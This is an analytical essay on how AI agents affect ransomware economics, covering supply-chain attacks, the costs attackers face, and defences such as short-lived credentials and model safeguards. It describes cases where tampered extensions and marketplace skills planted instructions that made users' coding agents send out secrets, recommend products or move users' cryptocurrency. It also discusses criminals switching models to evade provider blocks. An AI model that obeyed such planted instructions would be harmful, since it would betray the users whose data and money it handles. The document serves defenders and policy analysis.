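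This comparison slightly understates what agents can do, because the script had already covered the obvious places and models have improved a lot since. The malware also couldn't respond when an agent failed, while an intruder at the keyboard could try again. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 59% of the time. But an agent with no credit will fail on every attempt, so the real improvement would be smaller.

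### Theft from an agent's user

Criminals can profit from an installed agent without giving it a task. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín describes password-stealing malware that now also collects agents' access tokens, settings and conversation histories. One such program, CallbackBeaver, now also targets Cursor and Claude, and Rubín's team saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. Many of these programs download their list of targets from the criminal who runs them, so adding another agent may take only one new line in that list.

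An intruder could save more money by reading developers' conversations with an agent than by using the agent's labour. Developers ask agents about faults in their systems, and the answers may include the names of internal machines, security software and the people responsible for them. Rubín thinks a transcript can give an attacker information that would otherwise take days to collect. At $25 an hour, two eight-hour days of this work would cost $400, more than twice the $168 in model fees.

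Criminals have also used an agent's popularity to get malware onto computers. On 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The version on Anthropic's channels was unaffected. The extension installed a lasting means of remote access and ran with all the permissions of the person using the editor, according to *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026). It also gathered information about the computer, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The malicious code did this without using the agent.

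Tenable describes other malware that attaches itself to the coding agents it finds, so that it restarts whenever the developer opens a session. This helps the intruder keep access for longer, but again the agent does none of the post-exploitation work.

### The agent as labour

The clearest successor to the Nx attack involved Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. In early 2026 an attacker published a tampered version of Trivy's editor extension. Pillar Security reports that the extension started developers' own coding agents and told them to collect and send out keys, tokens and cloud passwords. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that the code was designed to use the local agent this way.

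GitHub rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity, a score based on what the code could do rather than how many victims it had. In GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), Google's open-source security team says only that the extension "attempts" to run AI tools. In another part of the same campaign, Claude Code recognised planted instructions and refused them within 82 seconds. Pillar Security calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack while it was happening.

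Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, include examples of both theft and labour. Users extend OpenClaw with "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills when ClawHub listed 2,857, and 824 by mid-February, when it listed more than 10,700. Their share of listings fell from about 12% to 8%.

ClawHub responded to the early discoveries by scanning its listings, but between February and May, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Three delivered password-stealing malware. The other two used the agents themselves. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend about 60 products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's digital wallet so that the publisher could buy a new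 token cheaply before its public launch.

These two schemes don't need a ransomware group, a negotiator or a victim who agrees to pay, so they avoid several bottlenecks in extortion. However, they depend on users who let an agent influence or handle their money, so the fittings company's coding agent would be of little use for either.

| Case | What the criminals wanted | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|
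| Nx, August 2025 | Secrets from developers' computers | Searched for files, with little success |
| Trivy extension, early 2026 | Secrets from developers' computers | Told to collect and send them; number of successes unknown |
| Three ClawHub skills, February–May 2026 | Passwords and other data | At most, helped to install the malware |
| Two ClawHub skills, February–May 2026 | Commissions and trading profits | Recommended products or moved users' money |
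| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Remote access | None |

### How widely agents are installed, and whether the saving is large

The figures of a third and a half from the Nx attack cover software developers and are more than a year old. Wiz found Gemini on roughly 15% of victims' computers, Amazon's agent on 5%, and Claude on most of those that had an agent. More recent numbers are less useful for estimating how common agents are. Cursor estimated that its tampered extension may have reached up to 5,000 users, according to Windows Forum's *Cursor Links Claude Code Extension Attack to Fireworks AI Breach* (2026). Rubín reports tens of thousands of users whose security software detected one of two stealers that look for agents' data, but doesn't say how many of them had an agent.

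None of this shows what share of ordinary office computers have an agent, but it is probably lower than the share of developers' computers that do. Suppose five of the fittings company's 300 employees write software and all five have an agent. If an affiliate bought one employee's login, it would have a 1 in 60 chance of belonging to one of those five. The affiliate could look for their laptops after getting in, but would have to do some of the exploration without an agent's help. A software company, where most employees might have agents, would be a much better target for this method.

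Ordinary scripts also search for files very cheaply. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes one criminal's scanner that collected 2,975 working keys and passwords from 1,742 computers in seven weeks of 2026. The criminal built the scanner with coding agents, but the scanning itself was automated, so the agents did not have to repeat their work for every victim. The scanner searched for files exposed online, which are easier to reach than files on a laptop, but the Nx script worked well on laptops too.

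An installed agent is more promising for work that a script can't do, such as interpreting an unfamiliar network and deciding where to go next. The Nx and Trivy attacks didn't test this, because both asked agents mainly to find or collect secrets. Intruders can also get this help from an agent they run themselves, where they at least know which model it uses and that the account has credit. For most ransomware affiliates, then, a victim's agent is a useful extra if they happen to find one, worth perhaps a tenth of the cost of an attempt.

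### Securing installed agents

A company can start by listing the agents its employees use and checking what each one stores, as Rubín recommends. The list should include extensions, add-ons and their versions, or the company won't know whether a warning such as Cursor's applies to it. Making the list might take the fittings company's IT team a day, but somebody has to keep it current, and employees lose some freedom if they have to report each new tool.

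The evidence is strongest for short-lived credentials. Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed them from public view. On 28 August the attackers used stolen tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. Most tokens that lasted only a few hours would have expired by then. The NVD also advised anyone with the tampered Trivy extension to replace their secrets, which is less work if most of them expire on their own. However, short-lived credentials require employees to sign in more often, and an agent on a long job may stop when its access runs out.

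Fewer standing permissions limit the damage an intruder can do before a token expires. If the factory's programmer doesn't need the payroll files, removing that access keeps the agent out of those files too. Rubín also recommends separate access for development and for live systems. The programmer then has to request access for unusual jobs, which may take a while at a company with three IT staff, but both measures also work against scripts and human intruders.

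If an employee has to approve every step an agent takes, a 200-step task at ten seconds per approval takes 33 minutes of their time, and most people would soon approve without reading. If the company requires approval only for five sensitive steps, such as sending data outside the company, the approvals take less than a minute. The company should enforce this rule where an ordinary user can't change it, because malware running under the user's account can often change whatever the user can.

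Isolation means confining the agent to a folder or a separate virtual machine that contains only what it needs. The folder limits that stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's runs in the Nx attack are a simple version of this. Isolation takes time to set up, and some tasks fail because the agent can't access a file it needs. It also doesn't stop malicious code that runs outside the folder or virtual machine, like the Nx script that found most of the secrets.

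Central logs would help a company discover misuse that the employee never notices. After the Nx attack, Wiz warned more than 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known they were affected. The evidence was often in employees' GitHub accounts, outside their employers' records. But a central copy of every conversation would also contain source code, passwords and private remarks, and Rubín advises keeping less of this material. A reasonable compromise is to record the agent's commands and outside connections but not the full conversations. Somebody still has to read the records, so at the fittings company they would mostly help to reconstruct an intrusion afterwards.

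Unit 42 recommends checking who published an add-on and auditing its files line by line. Few small companies have anyone who could do the audit, so they would do better to allow only a few add-ons from publishers they already trust. Waiting a day before installing routine updates would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available for only 11 hours. But waiting would also leave known flaws open for another day, so urgent security fixes need an exception. A day's delay would have done little against ClawHub's malicious skills, one of which was still available in May, two months after researchers exposed it.

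## Whether cheaper intrusions earn criminals more

An AI agent lowers the cost of an attempted break-in, whether the intruder or the victim runs it. But criminals' income depends on what victims pay, and ransom payments have not kept pace with break-ins. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts ransom payments in 2025 at about $820 million, down 8% from 2024, although criminals claimed 50% more victims. Income per claimed victim therefore fell by 39%.

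The figures are evidence about what happens to criminals' income when intrusions increase for any reason. They don't measure the effect of agents on revenue, because agents had little to do with most of these attacks.

### Counting ransoms and victims

Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency to addresses it has linked to ransomware groups. It keeps identifying more payments, so its first total for a year is usually too low. The 2024 total grew from $813 million to $892 million, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. The 2022 total grew by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. A revision of that size would put 2025 at just over $1 billion, a 14% rise instead of the 8% fall. Income per claimed victim would still be down by about a quarter.

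The number of claimed victims comes from ransomware groups' leak sites, which mostly list victims who refuse to pay because the groups often remove those who do. If groups listed only victims who don't pay, a fall in the payment rate from 50% to 28% would lengthen the lists by 44% with no increase in attacks. Some groups also repost old victims. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a group called DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, and that these were apparently older cases.

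Insurers' figures suggest that attacks have increased. The cyber insurance provider Cowbell saw 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Beazley Security, which belongs to another insurer, reported a 38% rise in ransomware cases for the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). Either company's count may have risen because it had more customers, but neither count relies on criminals' own claims.

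### Why the payment rates conflict

Estimates of how many victims pay differ partly because they cover different victims. Chainalysis seems to compare the payments it has traced with the victims that ransomware groups claim, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists its rates for earlier years. The consultancy S-RM counts its own clients, and Sim gives its rates in *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out*. Coveware, a Veeam company that handles extortion cases for victims, also counts its own clients, and its rates are in Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). The security company GuidePoint does the same, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026). The 48% in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers only organisations whose data the attackers encrypted.

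| Share of victims who paid | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 64% | 28% | – |
| Coveware | 30% | 24% | 23% and 19% in the first two quarters |
| S-RM | 14% | 24% | – |
| GuidePoint | – | 50% in the third quarter | 21% in the third quarter |
| Sophos, encrypted data only | – | – | 48% |

Chainalysis, Coveware and S-RM give similar figures for 2025, when roughly a quarter of ransomware victims paid. They disagree about 2024, and therefore about whether the payment rate collapsed, drifted down or rose. S-RM responded to more than 800 incidents in 2025, and IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that 45% of them, or about 360, involved ransomware. If S-RM handled a similar number the year before, its ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but a different mix of clients could explain it. Coveware has published figures for longer, and its annual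 average has fallen every year, from 77% to 24%, according to Veeam. That makes S-RM's 14% for 2024 look more like the result of an unusual year than the start of a recovery in payments.

Sophos' 48% is also closer to the other figures than it looks, because it applies only to victims whose data was encrypted. That happened in 56% of the attacks in its report, so if no other victims paid, 27% of all victims paid.

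GuidePoint's numbers are small, but they follow the same pattern as Chainalysis' totals. The company handled 18 negotiations in the third quarter of 2025 and 29 a year later, an increase of 61%, but the criminals collected about 11% less. About nine clients paid in the first period and six in the second, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000.

### Larger ransoms from fewer victims

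The median ransom payment measured by Chainalysis rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that this may be partly because criminals now contact victims' employees and customers and search the stolen data for material to use in threats.

Small payments may also have become rarer. If Chainalysis' rates apply to claimed victims, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025, and the average payment rose by about 40%. The median payment more than quadrupled. A median can rise that much faster than an average if many of the smallest payments disappear. If cheap labour were drawing criminals towards small firms, one would expect small payments to become more common, although most of 2025 came before the agents that did best on test networks.

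Figures for 2026 are less stable. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the average payment in the second quarter at $1,880,612 and the median at $150,000. In the third quarter, the average fell to $1,025,278 and the median rose to $400,000, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Coveware's percentages for the second quarter all fit a total of 99 cases, which would mean about 19 payments. With so few payments, a single ransom of $20 million would add about $1 million to the average, so neither change is strong evidence about the whole market. The payment rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without a payment.

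Nobody yet knows whether total ransom payments rose with leak-site listings in 2026, because Chainalysis publishes its annual total early in the following year. In its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Flashpoint counted 6,256 leak-site victims in the first half of 2026, up 32%, but had only 2025 payment figures to set beside that count. Listings reached a record in the third quarter, when the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims and GuidePoint 2,760.

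### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. They answered that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average over everyone they attack. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

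Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, divides attacks for profit by how their cost grows with the number of targets, N. An attack scales if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Phishing is a scalable attack, because sending a million emails costs little more than sending half a million. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, usually because somebody has to spend time on each one. Post-exploitation by a human affiliate is clearly non-scalable. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker using non-scalable methods reaches far fewer people and so has to choose targets worth much more than average. Many vulnerable people and firms were safe because an intruder would have earned more from the same week's work elsewhere.

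Choosing targets is also difficult, because an attacker can't see in advance who will pay. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible feature 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Medical tests rarely come close to that ratio. By Herley's figures, a mammogram is positive about 14 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't.

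Even a successful break-in may earn nothing. A thief with a bank password needs somebody to receive the transfer and send the money on before the bank reverses it, and each helper is useful only once or twice. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim sends the money in cryptocurrency, but the victim has to agree to pay.

An agent makes post-exploitation much cheaper per victim. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on a test network cost $168. At that price, a hundred victims would cost $16,800, compared with $200,000 if human labour costs $2,000 per victim. Post-exploitation is still not scalable in Herley's sense, because a second victim costs about as much in model fees as the first.

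### When an agent turns a loss into a profit

Suppose an intruder spends $439 on access and $2,000 on labour for each victim, every attempt succeeds technically, and 28% of victims pay. If each payment is $60,000, the intruder collects an average of $16,800 per victim and keeps $14,361 after costs. Replacing the labour with a $168 agent run raises that profit by 13%, to $16,193.

Attacking a victim who might pay a $5,000 ransom brings in $1,400 on average, before costs. The attempt loses $1,039 with paid labour and earns $793 with the agent. The agent saves the same $1,832 on a larger victim, but for the smaller one the saving determines whether the attack is worthwhile. It lowers the smallest worthwhile ransom from about $8,700 to about $2,200.

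Only some of these inputs are measurements. The access price and the payment rate are averages from real crime, and the $168 comes from a test without a security team. The labour cost is an assumption, set at twice the middle estimate from the evidence on criminal wages. The $5,000 payment, the certainty of success and the equal likelihood that small and large victims will pay are also assumptions. The next table shows the intruder's expected profit per attempt when one input changes at a time.

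| What changes | $60,000, paid labour | $60,000, agent | $5,000, paid labour | $5,000, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $14,361 | $16,193 | –$1,039 | $793 |
| Half of attempts succeed | $5,961 | $7,793 | –$1,739 | $93 |
| One attempt in five succeeds | $921 | $2,753 | –$2,159 | –$327 |
| Someone supervises the agent for eight hours, at $25 an hour | $14,361 | $15,993 | –$1,039 | $593 |
| 37% of victims pay | $19,761 | $21,593 | –$589 | $1,243 |
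| 15% of victims pay | $6,561 | $8,393 | –$1,689 | $143 |

The 37% is S-RM's rate for industrial and manufacturing firms. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to the cost of interrupted business. That rate is probably the best one to use for the company that makes kitchen fittings. The 15% is Coveware's rate for victims who lost only data, in the second quarter of 2026.

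The intruder's profit depends more on how often attempts succeed than on how long the agent needs supervision. With a $5,000 victim, the intruder could watch the agent for more than 30 hours and still break even, but would lose money if only one attempt in five worked. With a $60,000 ransom, the agent's saving is modest if the intruder usually succeeds. If only one attempt in five works, the agent triples the profit, because failed attempts would otherwise use up most of the intruder's earnings.

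The agent also makes choosing the right victims less important. At $5,000, an intruder with paid labour breaks even if 49% of victims pay, while one with an agent needs only 12%. If only one small firm in a hundred would pay, the intruder with paid labour would need to find a feature about 94 times as common among payers as among other firms. The one with an agent would need a feature about 14 times as common, which is roughly as informative as a mammogram.

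So the change may most affect victims who were previously too small to be worth attacking. GuidePoint expects this too, and tells insurers and companies to revisit risk models "that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor". Small firms are also easier to attack. Sophos found that 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

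Hinton's example of agents' reach is a campaign against print-management servers, in which one actor compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 395 in all. The campaign is strong evidence that break-ins can scale, but we can't tell from it whether any of the 395 paid, or how much work it would have taken to make them pay.

In 2024, half of the payments behind Chainalysis' median were below $12,738, so some criminals were already making money from small ransoms. This suggests that expensive labour was not keeping small victims safe. These criminals may have worked very cheaply, as in the lowest estimate of criminals' costs, or encrypted a single computer without exploring the rest of the network. An agent would replace perhaps $100 of their labour, so at $168 it would cost them more than it saved.

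### What else a small ransom has to pay for

The illustration doesn't deduct other people's cuts. If the ransomware group keeps 20% of the ransom and launderers take 20% of the rest, the profit from using the agent on a $5,000 victim falls from $793 to $289. Ten hours of negotiation at $25 an hour would reduce it further to $39. After all three deductions, the profit on a $60,000 victim would be nearly $9,900.

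Negotiating with a small victim also takes time that an affiliate could spend on a richer one. An affiliate who can handle three negotiations a month expects about $48,600 from three larger victims and about $2,400 from three smaller ones, before anyone takes a cut. That affiliate has no reason to attack small firms while larger ones are available, however cheap the break-in. Small firms become attractive once the larger ones run out, or to newcomers who can't break into those. A gang could also avoid negotiating by demanding a fixed price.

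AI might ease this bottleneck as well. Chainalysis mentions ransomware groups that experimented with AI-driven negotiation in mid-2025. Arete (2026), a company that responds to attacks, reports that groups appeared to be using AI more in the first half of 2026 to find valuable information in stolen data. If that raises the average payment by 11%, an intruder attacking $60,000 victims gains as much as from the entire labour saving, so better threats could matter more than cheaper intrusions.

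### When too many criminals ask for money

The illustration also uses a fixed payment rate, but victims might pay less often if agents led to many more extortion attempts. One gang's record suggests that victims do respond this way.

Cl0p specialises in stealing data from many organisations at once through a single flaw in software they all use, so each additional victim costs it very little. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, and that Cl0p probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Cl0p's latest campaign used a flaw in Windchill, a program for managing product designs. The group had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments.

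Part of the difference is that the Windchill data Cl0p stole was mostly engineering files, which put victims under less legal pressure than customers' personal details would have. The 2026 payments that researchers could trace to ShinyHunters, another group that steals data without encrypting it, averaged about $600,000. Mass theft can still pay well, but breaking into more companies doesn't earn criminals more if the stolen data isn't worth a ransom.

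Victims have also learned that criminals break promises. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete in return for a ransom. In June 2026 the software company Klue reportedly paid a group called Icarus, but other criminals turned out to have samples of the same data. Leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group later identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. A group that cheats keeps its ransom but makes victims warier of dealing with other groups.

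Victims are now spread across more criminal groups. Check Point counted 117 groups with at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, including 42 that had not appeared before. The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. New groups have no reputation for keeping their word and little reason to protect the reputations of other groups. Some groups also attack each other. In September, ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's leak site and demanded money and a public apology.

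Herley also said, in a talk at the US National Science Foundation, that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for all of them. In *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, Schneier (2012) quotes an argument that slim profits and ruthless competition help to explain why few criminals get rich. If an agent lets every affiliate attack five times as many firms, several affiliates may reach the same weak network, and a company that has just paid one gang has less money to pay the next. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs are already moving towards smaller firms and "working harder for diminishing returns".

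Agents could instead raise criminals' earnings by making encryption cheaper. The Silent Ransom Group saves labour by stealing data without encrypting anything, but this gives victims less reason to pay. Coveware expects some groups to go back to disrupting victims' systems because the results are more predictable. To do that well, an intruder has to find the backups and gain control of the network, which agents are best at. Suppose an agent let a gang raise its payment rate from 15%, the share of Coveware's data-theft victims who pay, to the 48% in Sophos' report. On a $60,000 ransom, the change would be worth $19,800 per attempt, more than ten times the labour saving, but this is an upper limit at best because the two samples are very different.

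Victims could be worse off even if criminals' revenue stayed flat, because a firm that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million.

### What would show a shift to smaller victims

Such a shift is unlikely to appear in Coveware's data, because a firm facing a $5,000 demand has little reason to hire a professional negotiator. The median victim in that data had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the first. Attacks by individuals and very small groups, which agents ought to make easier, rose from 13% of Coveware's cases to 17% and then fell to 6% in the third quarter. Such swings are hard to interpret in a sample of about a hundred.

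Insurers could provide better evidence by publishing attacks per thousand customers for each size of company. This rate wouldn't rise just because an insurer signed up more customers, and it would include firms that never appear on a leak site. If agents are causing more attacks, the rate should rise fastest among firms that have hardly any security staff and too little money to have interested a human intruder. A similar rise at every size would suggest a more general cause, such as a newly discovered flaw in widely used software.

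Sales of access might provide an earlier signal. Chainalysis finds that ransom payments tend to rise about 30 days after access brokers receive unusually large sums. Darkweb IQ's monthly figures add up to about 8,900 privately offered footholds in 2025, and the figure for January 2026 was only 4% higher than for January 2025. If affiliates using AI agents are making many more attempts, they need either more of these footholds or another way in.

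The sizes of individual ransoms would be the most direct evidence. In the illustration, ransoms between about $2,200 and $8,700 are worth pursuing only with an agent. Chainalysis could count the payments in that range for each month of 2026. If their number rises sharply and the median ransom falls, agents have probably made small victims worth attacking, even if the total paid barely changes. If the total and the median both rise, it is more likely that criminals are getting better at extorting the kinds of companies they already attacked.

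## Whether model limits, police action and payment rules raise criminals' costs

AI companies can make agents harder for criminals to use, police can disrupt the rest of their business, and governments can restrict what victims pay. On the middle estimate of an intruder's costs, a crew without an agent needs a ransom of about $55,000 to make an attempt worthwhile, and a crew with a $168 agent needs about $37,000. Limits on models can remove at most that $18,000 advantage, because intruders can always go back to doing the work themselves, but this limit doesn't apply to police action and payment rules.

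### How AI companies limit their models

Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts, block individual requests and relax the blocks for security professionals who verify their identity. A ban usually comes after some of the harm is done, because investigations start from misuse that has already happened. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, though these include scammers and authoritarian governments.

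Automated blocking acts sooner. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that check each request and stop prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. Other requests are harder to judge, because a company's hired tester and an affiliate who has bought a login may both ask an agent to explore a network. Anthropic directs legitimate users who need such work to its verification programme. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which is a step between blocking and banning.

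If blocking ruins one agent-run attempt in four after the intruder has paid for everything, the smallest worthwhile ransom for the crew with an agent rises from $37,000 to $49,000, which removes two-thirds of the agent's advantage. If it ruins one in three, the advantage disappears. But an experienced affiliate can finish the work by hand or switch models, losing perhaps an hour, while a beginner may have to give up. Blocking should therefore do most to discourage the unskilled newcomers whom agents would otherwise let in.

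The forum evidence fits this, since Hughes and colleagues found that guardrails were having a real effect on ordinary users. But determined criminals have carried on. The hacker behind the campaign of 25 September, for example, apparently still used Claude Code months after Anthropic described its new safeguards. Criminals also move between models, so a ban by one provider may interrupt only part of a crime.

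Counts of banned accounts don't show how quickly their owners started again. If a replacement account and the time to set it up cost $100, and a ban follows every second attempt, bans raise the cost of an attempt by $50, or about 3%. The rise in underground prices for AI accounts suggests that replacements are getting more expensive, though higher demand would also raise prices. If criminals respond by stealing accounts, ordinary users may also bear some of the cost. Forlini reports that in October 2026 a hacker used an autonomous model to break into accounts on the coding platform OpenCode and spent as much as $1,700 of some users' money.

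### What verification costs defenders

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with two.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
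| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure | Organisations | None; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | – |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised tests, research into flaws | Organisations | – |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication. The fittings company's remote-access service requires only a password, so the company might have to add a second login step before it qualified. It would also have to apply before it needed help, because even a two-day decision is too slow if an intruder breaks in on Friday evening and encrypts everything by Sunday.

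Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block legitimate work by approved users. Anthropic normally keeps data from people in the programme to watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest and strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for organisations with Daybreak Red, so a small IT team with Blue would get more refusals from Astra than from some older models.

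Small companies often depend on outside security firms, which face an extra step. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers, which it aims to decide in about a week, and it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal use and directs firms that serve customers to a partner programme. The extra step is manageable for a security firm, because it applies once and can then help many clients. On balance the programmes are worth having, because without them the blocks that stop criminals would also stop the people investigating them.

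An approved account would also be valuable to a thief. Anthropic reduces this risk by allowing at most 75 people in an organisation to use Red Team Access and at most 25 to use Specialized Access.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Bans and blocks don't work on somebody who runs a downloaded model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes a model's files can never withdraw the model, monitor its users or ban them. Guardrails on hosted models can therefore keep a given level of ability from criminals only until an open-weight model reaches it.

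The length of that delay depends on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks, but on AISI's simulated networks it only matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and in *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Post-exploitation resembles the simulated networks more than the short tasks, so about seven months is probably the better estimate for affiliates.

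*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones, the test network most like the fittings company's, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, which were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to release the model's files by 27 July, a little earlier than one would expect from AISI's usual gap for a model that could complete the network even once.

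An open model that finishes only one attempt in ten is still at a big disadvantage if failures are expensive. The best closed models finished six or seven in ten. AISI puts the price of a long run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. If those prices applied here and every failure wasted a $439 login, each success would cost about $870 with a closed model and $4,850 with an open one. If an open model succeeded three times in ten, its cost per success would fall to about $1,600. So in July 2026, keeping criminals away from the best models could still add thousands of dollars to the cost of each success, but a fairly modest improvement in open models would remove most of that extra cost.

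### What it costs to run an open model privately

The $46 is GLM-5.2's advertised price on its developer's own service. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 for a run of the same length but got less far through the network. A developer may notice a criminal using its service, so complete privacy requires renting or buying hardware.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer's memory can hold. Suppose a criminal rents a server with eight large graphics chips for $3 per chip per hour. An intrusion that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would then cost about $370, more than twice Astra's $168. If the server can handle ten intrusions at once, the cost falls to $37 each. Private hosting therefore suits a group running many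 intrusions at once better than a beginner, who would also have to set up the server.

Smaller models may eventually remove this obstacle too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models' general performance within a year. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a model comparable to the one that first finished The Last Ones in April 2026 could run on a home computer by April 2027.

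### The dispute over restricting open models

Kimi K3's performance started a political argument in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict open models.

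Advocates say that open models increase competition and give customers more control, and they expect defenders to benefit too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change tactics in a week.

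Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies wanting a ban. In Anthropic's position statement, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks testing should settle the question.

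Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of this position, including the White House adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic does sell closed models, but the letter's signatories have interests too, most obviously Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

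A ban on business use would not raise criminals' costs, because criminals would ignore it, and a company in Hugging Face's position might lose the model it needs during an attack. Mandatory testing could do more, but only if a bad result could stop or change a release. Amodei accepts that such testing would have to include China. America's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models.

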